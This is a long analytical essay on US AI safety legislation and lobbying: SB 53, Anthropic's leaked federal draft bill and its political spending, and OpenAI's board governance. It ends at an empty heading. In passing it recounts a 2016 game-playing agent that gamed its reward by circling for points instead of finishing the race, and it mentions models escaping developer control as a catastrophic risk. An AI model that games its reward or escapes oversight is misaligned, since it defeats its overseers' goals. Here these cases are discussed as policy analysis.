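SB 53 also provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. Universities and national laboratories get four seats, labour organisations three, and public-interest advocates, such as ethicists and consumer-rights groups, three. Technical experts fill the other four. The law reserves no seat for AI companies or civil-rights groups, though a civil-rights representative could qualify for one of the public-interest seats. The consortium is an advisory board that starts work only if the state funds it and dissolves after it reports.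 SB 53 gives labour and public-interest groups no comparable role in reviewing developers' safety plans.

### New York and other states

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had called too short in California.

In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) said it had supported new transparency laws in several states. It did not name them or say what amendments it had sought, so the claim is harder to assess than its record in California. In the same statement, Anthropic called transparency alone "insufficient" and repeated the main requests from Amodei's June essay, which were for outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. These requests go well beyond SB 53, and the outside testing resembles the audits that California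 had dropped.

Anthropic has said throughout that it would prefer one federal standard, but it opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) objected that the proposal offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

### David Sacks's accusation

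Two weeks after SB 53 became law, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who look closely at modern AI find "true creatures". He said he was "deeply afraid", noting that Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool and that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code for their successors.

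Clark's proposals were milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and the companies to listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit such a crisis.

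David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on October 14. He accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His colleague Sriram Krishnan complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

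Sacks made claims about both motive and influence, and Clark's speech offers some evidence on motive. Clark recalled a blog post that he and Amodei had published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game, and instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle endlessly through a high-scoring spot, crashing and catching fire. Amodei said at the time that the boat "explains the safety problem". Because they voiced this worry more than four years before Anthropic existed, it is unlikely that they invented it to help the company, although a company can still use a fear its founders sincerely hold.

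The claim about influence is exaggerated. SB 1047 was advancing in 2024 while Anthropic withheld its support. SB 53 had passed the state senate by 37 votes to 0 well before Anthropic endorsed it.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine.

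A week after the accusation, Amodei wrote in reply that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups, and that damaging its own customers would make no sense. This answers only part of the charge, because Anthropic could gain from a law that held back rival start-ups training their own frontier models without affecting the customers that build apps on Claude.

The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks was also a venture capitalist. Neither man's opinion is strong evidence, but the costs of a law like SB 53 are easier to examine.

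### Who pays for compliance

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. This figure is hypothetical, not an estimate of the cost of SB 53. Anthropic, the largest company in the table, was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), an edition of Fortune's "Eye on AI" newsletter.

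| Company | Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | $10 million | 50% |
| Growing start-up | $100 million | 5% |
| Company just above SB 53's revenue threshold | $500 million | 1% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $65 billion | 0.008% |

A law without exemptions would therefore do what Sacks feared. It could ruin the small start-up, and Anthropic would hardly notice it.

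SB 53 avoids most of this with two thresholds. The full duties apply only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Neither start-up in the table would pay the $5 million.

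A start-up above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must still report critical incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. If these duties cost $100,000 a year, they would take 1% of the small start-up's revenue and 0.1% of the growing one's. Either company would already be spending far more than that on computing. SB 1047 would have covered models above the same computing threshold only if they also cost more than $100 million to train.

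The thresholds leave some competitors at a disadvantage. A company with revenue just above $500 million pays about 130 times as large a share of it as Anthropic does, and a young frontier developer of that size is the kind of rival Anthropic might like to slow down. Still, the handicap is modest, because complying costs that company 1% of its revenue and would reach 5% only if the law cost it $25 million a year.

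Amodei says Anthropic supported the revenue exemption and proposed an early version of it. The company gave up nothing by doing so, since its own revenue was already running at $7 billion a year, but its support is hard to explain if the company's aim was to burden start-ups.

The numbers better support the opposite complaint, that SB 53 is too weak. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in as revenue in about eight minutes at its August 2026 pace. The threat of such a small fine adds little credibility to the company's safety reports, and bad publicity from a lawsuit would matter much more.

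Sacks has a better case against the stronger rules that Anthropic has sought since 2026. In August he said a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license American drivers, would leave models waiting for tests and approval. The harm from such delays is harder to fix with a revenue threshold. An established developer can keep selling its current model while it waits, but a challenger awaiting approval for its first competitive model may have nothing to sell. The extent of the harm would depend largely on whether the law set a deadline for the tests and which models had to take them.

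In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three weeks after access resumed, Anthropic was still asking for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. This is better evidence of the company's sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53, though after an improvised suspension it might also have wanted a more predictable procedure.

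### Political spending

By 2026 AI companies and their investors were also fighting over AI regulation by spending on elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic.

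Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit organisation, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, when it said that the group could not use either gift to influence an election. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the first gift had not mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates.

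The restriction makes less difference than it seems to, because a group that gets $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so Anthropic's first gift made up at most a quarter of the total. In July, Baeza Garcia (*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026) reported that Amodei had also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists him among the donors to the Public First network.

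The most expensive fight directly concerned a state AI law. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. On either count, the race accounted for a large part of the two networks' spending on primaries, which Sledge puts at $50.7 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

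AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the election cycle. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. The threat of spending may still influence legislators who don't want to be the next target, but election results cannot measure that effect.

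Anthropic describes its donations as a counterweight to the "vast resources" of groups that oppose safeguards. One such group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million, so the description is fair nationally. In Bores's race, however, the side Anthropic backed spent almost twice as much as its opponents.

*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the campaign-finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center, criticises AI political donors even when they favour regulation. It counts Anthropic among the companies and individuals who gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies. Anthropic would dispute that description of its own gifts, given the restriction it placed on them. But the watchdog is mainly concerned that a few very rich donors get influence that ordinary citizens cannot match, which would be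 true even if the donors had good intentions.

The gifts are also poor evidence of those intentions. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.06% of a year's revenue at its August rate, and a company would pay that much for rules it wanted whether its reasons were public-spirited or commercial.

### A seat at the table

"We don't want to sit on the sidelines while these policies are developed," Anthropic wrote when it announced the first gift. The argument, which extends the company's reason for building powerful AI, is that legislators will consult the industry, and if a safety-focused developer stays away, they will hear only from companies that want fewer rules. On this view, such a developer should keep building frontier models because doing so gives it the knowledge and standing to be heard.

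SB 53 provides some support for this. No other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with" the law. Anthropic's endorsement let legislators answer the objection that no serious AI company could accept such rules. Anthropic had offered similar support in its July 2024 letter, reporting that it had applied its own safety policy to two major launches and found the burden reasonable, which an outside critic could not say from experience. Such testimony is useful even from an interested party, because a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be more inclined to exaggerate the burden.

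Amodei defended the company's approach in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker and Sacks had criticised it on a podcast. He thought Silicon Valley libertarians were too quick to see all regulation as capture and people elsewhere were too quick to see it as a check on corporate power, when its effect depended on what the rule contained. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and how advanced a model is. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running the models takes so much computing, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

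Anthropic's record in California supports part of this defence. The company did favour exemptions for small companies, but in 2024 it also tried to lighten the duties of frontier developers, which Amodei does not mention in his summary.

Fortune's columnist sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where the cost of training leaves so few competitors that losing even one would matter.

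Amodei also conceded that the public's distrust of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. If he is right, a company will not persuade many people that it proposes rules for the public's benefit, even if it does.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called in the publication Transformer for people to leave frontier companies. His call conflicts with the seat-at-the-table argument, which depends on safety-minded people staying. Supporters of that argument tend to overlook the drawbacks of staying. A safety-focused developer still has to release competitive models to keep its position, which adds to the race it warns about, and its reputation for safety may help it recruit people who would refuse to work for a less careful company. People who leave can advise governments without a salary or shares at stake.

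Leaving also has drawbacks. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months, and the company can hire a replacement who worries less. If only the most cautious staff left, the remaining advice from inside the industry would get worse. Departures would do more good if the law gave outsiders access to models and test results, because former employees could then work as independent evaluators with current information. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to give any evaluator access.

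The title of JJ Lansing's article of the same month, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, identifies a weakness in the company's position. By October 2026, Anthropic had proposed the exemptions, funded a political network and drafted a federal bill. A developer can tell legislators what a test costs or how a safeguard failed without also doing these things. Anthropic's technical knowledge justifies such testimony, but it gives the company no special claim to decide how much risk the public should accept or who should pay when something goes wrong.

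Clark had said much the same in the speech that angered Sacks. He told an audience of AI specialists to spend less time persuading people of their views on the risks and more time listening, because the rest of the world "deserves" a vote. Giving Anthropic a seat is compatible with giving others a vote if labour groups, civil-rights organisations and independent evaluators also have seats, and legislators can check the company's claims with someone it does not pay.

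## Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill, October 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. Outsiders could now compare it with Anthropic's public proposal from four months earlier, and many AI safety advocates disliked what they found.

### What Anthropic had asked for in public

Amodei's June essay came with a legislative proposal, which Anthropic calls its Advanced AI Framework. He proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block models. A government agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration could do the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do them. Developers would also have to report incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model.

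Amodei wanted the blocking power to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and he doubted that it was safe to entrust very capable AI entirely to governments or to companies. He also warned, from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, that a company following a rigid list of requirements could spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly mattered and miss some of the biggest risks.

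Anthropic says it has maintained since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, used those words in a statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Overriding state laws without such a standard could leave people in California or New York with less protection than they already have.

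In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. It proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and the industry govern the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but asked who should set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could suit the leading company because its rivals would be less able to overtake it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was still offering the draft bill to Congress in September, the month Amodei published the essay.

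### How the draft would have worked

The process would begin with outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. According to Shakeel Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), they would need no licence and have no official standards to meet, so in effect they would certify themselves. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

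An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An evaluator that got an alarming result in the first week of a six-week assessment could therefore wait until the seventh week to report it.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk on Amodei's June list, was not a ground for blocking a model, although Hashim says other parts of the draft dealt with it.

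Cimino says Anthropic took the thresholds directly from California law. But California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so a high threshold there limits which dangers a company has to plan for and write about. In the draft, the same numbers would limit which dangers the government could stop.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. A judge with no background in biology might have to decide independently whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The clause would also prevent a lenient evaluator's favorable report from binding the court.

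The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), no other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers. These include SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei had said in June that Anthropic helped to pass all three. States could keep their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and their courts could still hear liability claims.

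Finally, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July. The act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that they and four other members from both parties had released in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. The June draft covered much more than safety, including workforce training and AI literacy.

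The June text's provisions for frontier developers included transparency duties, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), also lists compulsory third-party audits and civil penalties for companies that broke key obligations.

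Some people who wanted stronger regulation also criticised the June text. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the legal research organisation LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws was so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. A bill weaker than FRONTIER could therefore still resemble it in its preemption of state laws, the part that worried Bullock most.

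### One dangerous model under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday its evaluator finishes testing and concludes that the model would give a determined group of amateurs a 1-in-20 chance of making a pathogen that kills 2,000 people. The developer believes its filters would stop them.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has until Thursday to report, which could leave the Commerce Department one day to write a petition and persuade a judge. The developer's lawyers could argue that the risk is not imminent because nobody knows of a group planning such an attack. They could also dispute how to apply the 50-person threshold. A successful attack would kill 2,000 people, so a 5% chance of success gives an average toll of 100. If the chance were 2%, the average would fall to 40, below the threshold, although a successful attack would still kill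 2,000. The developer could go ahead until the judge ruled, and if it released the weights for anyone to download, a later order could not recover the copies.

The FRONTIER Act would require the evaluator to meet official standards, which would make it harder for the developer to choose a lenient one and give the evaluator's warning more weight. Either bill would override most state laws on frontier AI, but under the FRONTIER Act a state court or legislature could still try to suspend the model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which Anthropic's draft would rule out. The civil penalties in the June text could discourage a developer from breaking its obligations, but a company in a close race might weigh a fine against the value of releasing on time.

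No federal statute in force in October 2026 would require the developer to hire the evaluator, and President Trump had set up only voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. State disclosure laws might reveal the danger, but a summary published with a new model gives officials little time to react. If federal officials did learn of the danger, they might act within hours, since they had already used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. Mowshowitz says this means the government can already take a model down first and argue later. He calls the method "terrible" and ad hoc, and says its first use damaged relations with US allies. The response to the same model might range from immediate shutdown to no action, depending on which officials were in charge.

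Whether the draft would make this model harder to stop depends largely on whether officials could still use export controls. Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency or official may suspend a model, suggests that they could not. If that account is complete, the draft would have removed the only tool that federal officials had used to take down a frontier model. Cimino says the new court procedure would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, officials would have kept export controls as the fast route and gained a slow but more predictable one through the courts.

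### When the developer pays the evaluator

The draft's rule on payment would stop a developer from offering an evaluator a bonus for a good result, but the developer could still hire a different evaluator the following year. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report in the first year could cost it $8 million in later fees, even though it would still be paid for that year. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

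A licence would give the evaluator more than its reputation to lose by being lenient. If it has five such clients, losing its licence after the first year would cost it $40 million in later fees. If the chance of the regulator catching a lenient report and revoking the licence is above 20%, the expected loss is more than the $8 million that honesty would cost the evaluator.

The government could also choose the evaluators and let developers pay them. That would spare taxpayers the cost and remove most of the evaluators' reason to please the developers. Developers would worry about evaluators who did not understand their systems or might leak secrets, but the government could handle both problems through licensing.

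The court procedure makes the choice of evaluator even more important. Mowshowitz argues that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The Commerce Department would have to build its case largely on what that evaluator chose to examine and report, then prove it to a judge who owed no deference to the department or the evaluator.

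### The backlash

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make court orders blocking or restricting frontier models harder to get than under existing law. Hashim, who writes for the AI publication Transformer, said the draft undermined Anthropic's argument that building frontier AI gives it a seat at the table.

Hashim also objected to the timing. Obernolte and Trahan had floated their bill in June, before a summer in which AI systems caused a series of incidents and employees of AI companies warned of disaster. He thought that stronger state laws were imminent and that a weak federal law could block them and use up the public's interest in regulation.

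The ban on new standards drew criticism too. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". Hashim called the rigidity indefensible because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, might arrive the following year. The ban was also hard to reconcile with Amodei's own warning about rigid laws, because although the draft avoided setting detailed requirements too early, it gave nobody outside Congress the power to add them later.

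The critics also liked parts of the draft. Hashim thought its provisions on company security, automated AI research and models that escape containment were better than FRONTIER's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than FRONTIER in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override state laws.

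### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic at first stood by the text. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

After several days of criticism, Cimino published a longer reply. He said federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices. The draft left out some things the company wanted, including Amodei's September ideas on slowing down, because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

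Cimino made his clearest concession on preemption. He said the language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft overrode state laws because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere. That is an ordinary reason to compromise, but a company that starts with the compromise has less to offer in negotiations.

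Cimino conceded less on blocking. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but he agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government never used the power. He also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary in scale, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace safety, the government can get a temporary restraining order without notice.

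On December 7, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that he had not read the document, that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete text, and that the preemption language was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

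That explains how the draft came about better than it explains the company's first response. If the document was not a formal bill and went further than Amodei wanted, the spokesperson should not have called it a bill of sensible policies that Congress should act on.

### Amodei's five measures

A week before giving that account, Amodei had published a stricter set of proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements, which Andrew Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

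1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a commercial release, and also training or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
3. Evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
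4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would moderate the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei also addressed preemption in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

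The letter reversed or tightened the parts of the draft that had drawn the most criticism:

| Issue | Public position before the leak | Draft bill, October | Amodei's letter, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves private evaluators | The government authorises and inspects them | They certify themselves and register | Government agencies license them |
| Who can block a model | The government, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions | A federal court, if Commerce proves its case | The government, through a defined administrative process |
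| What the government can block | Release | Release or use, above the damage thresholds | Release, and frontier training or use inside the company |
| State safety laws | Override only for a very strong federal standard | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | States free to go further in most areas |

Anthropic also adopted some measures voluntarily. It had already begun working with evaluators inside the company. It now promised to wait 14 days after training each model before letting it do research to improve future models, and it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the extra time was for improving security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended), and that no incident had prompted the delay.

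The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would delay all of them, though critics may still see the shorter wait as a lack of commitment. The training delay looks more costly, although investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

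The reception was mixed. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei on state laws and liability, but considered Anthropic's own safety practices "woefully inadequate" for the systems it was racing to build. The conservative magazine National Review said the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Even embedded evaluators would meet that need only if someone other than the developer chose them and could learn their findings.

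Cohen also expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the incoming Democratic Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate. If Cohen is right, Amodei could ask for strict rules in late 2026 with little risk of having to follow them soon, so the letter is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would accept.

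### Capture, fear or a drafting error

The draft fits the kind of regulatory capture in which a company seeks weak rules. Allowing unlicensed evaluators and setting a single federal standard would have eased regulation for every frontier developer, including OpenAI and Google, so the draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to hold back its rivals.

The draft also resembled the lighter version of SB 1047 that Anthropic had sought in 2024. But by October 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for binding regulation, so it was harder to defend the same preferences by saying the science was too young.

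Fear of arbitrary government action explains the blocking procedure better. After the June suspension, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to examine the evidence. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. The fear is reasonable because officials could use a blocking power to punish a company they disliked. But a judge could guard against that while weighing the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The fear also doesn't explain why the draft overrode state disclosure laws, which have little to do with federal officials suspending models.

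A drafting error is most believable for preemption, because the text contradicted a position Anthropic says it has held since 2024, and both Cimino and Amodei conceded that the wording was wrong. It is less believable for the evaluators, because the June proposal called for private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, and a team turning that proposal into a bill would have had to leave out the words about authorisation and inspection.

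The four main disputed provisions, on evaluators, blocking, preemption and new standards, all favoured developers. If each had been an independent mistake, equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four favouring developers would be 1 in 16. But critics tend to pick out the provisions that favour developers, and the draft was stricter than FRONTIER on security, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

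No single explanation covers the whole draft. Fear of the government probably shaped the court procedure, and careless drafting may have widened the preemption. The weak rules for evaluators look most like a company protecting its own convenience, whether or not anyone there thought of it that way. All of this is consistent with Amodei being sincere in his essays. But if he had not read the draft, the essays were still a poor guide to what his company was asking Congress for, and would have misled a legislator who trusted them.

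Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised changes, after outsiders read the text and compared it with a rival bill. The November letter may have responded to that criticism, but the Democrats had also won control of Congress in the meantime, which gave every AI company a reason to expect stricter rules. The next bill text Anthropic gives to Congress will be better evidence than the letter, if the public gets to read it.

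## The boards that control OpenAI and Anthropic

The public learned how far Anthropic's draft bill departed from Amodei's essays only because someone leaked the bill. A governing board could notice such a difference earlier. A chief executive has more to lose by breaking a promise if people with no stake in the company can dismiss them for it, and officials then have more reason to believe the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outsiders this kind of power, and those at OpenAI once used it.

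### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors could earn a capped return and had no say in who sat on the board. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no seat.

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three held no equity in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. D'Angelo had a possible conflict of interest, because Quora also sold access to chatbots. Three more outsiders had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. One of them, Reid Hoffman, left to avoid conflicts with his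 AI investments.

On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the next board, blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out worries about product safety as a cause. The two explanations may overlap, since Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

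The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were loyal to Altman but also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter too. Altman returned, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed on with two new members, and Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

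The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled it. But the dismissal could last only if OpenAI could keep operating without him, and Microsoft had the computing power and money to employ everyone who left. Investors who had no vote on the board therefore helped to reverse the dismissal.

The directors also helped their opponents by explaining so little. Employees who might have accepted a documented complaint about safety had nothing to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. A better-prepared board might have won, but the episode still gives later directors a reason to hesitate.

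### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities, and a coalition of California nonprofits urged them to protect OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring on October 28.

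The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft got about 27%. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can order precautions and halt a model's release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but cannot join the board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

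These terms are much stronger than what OpenAI had before. When it set up the safety committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September.

The foundation's board and the company's board are still not fully separate. At first, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so a director could approve a launch for the company and then review it for the foundation. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, counting Kolter, were not on the company's board.

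The foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors are supposed to ignore that loss when they decide safety matters, but they are not disinterested in the way a regulator would be.

OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation in November 2026, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

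### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

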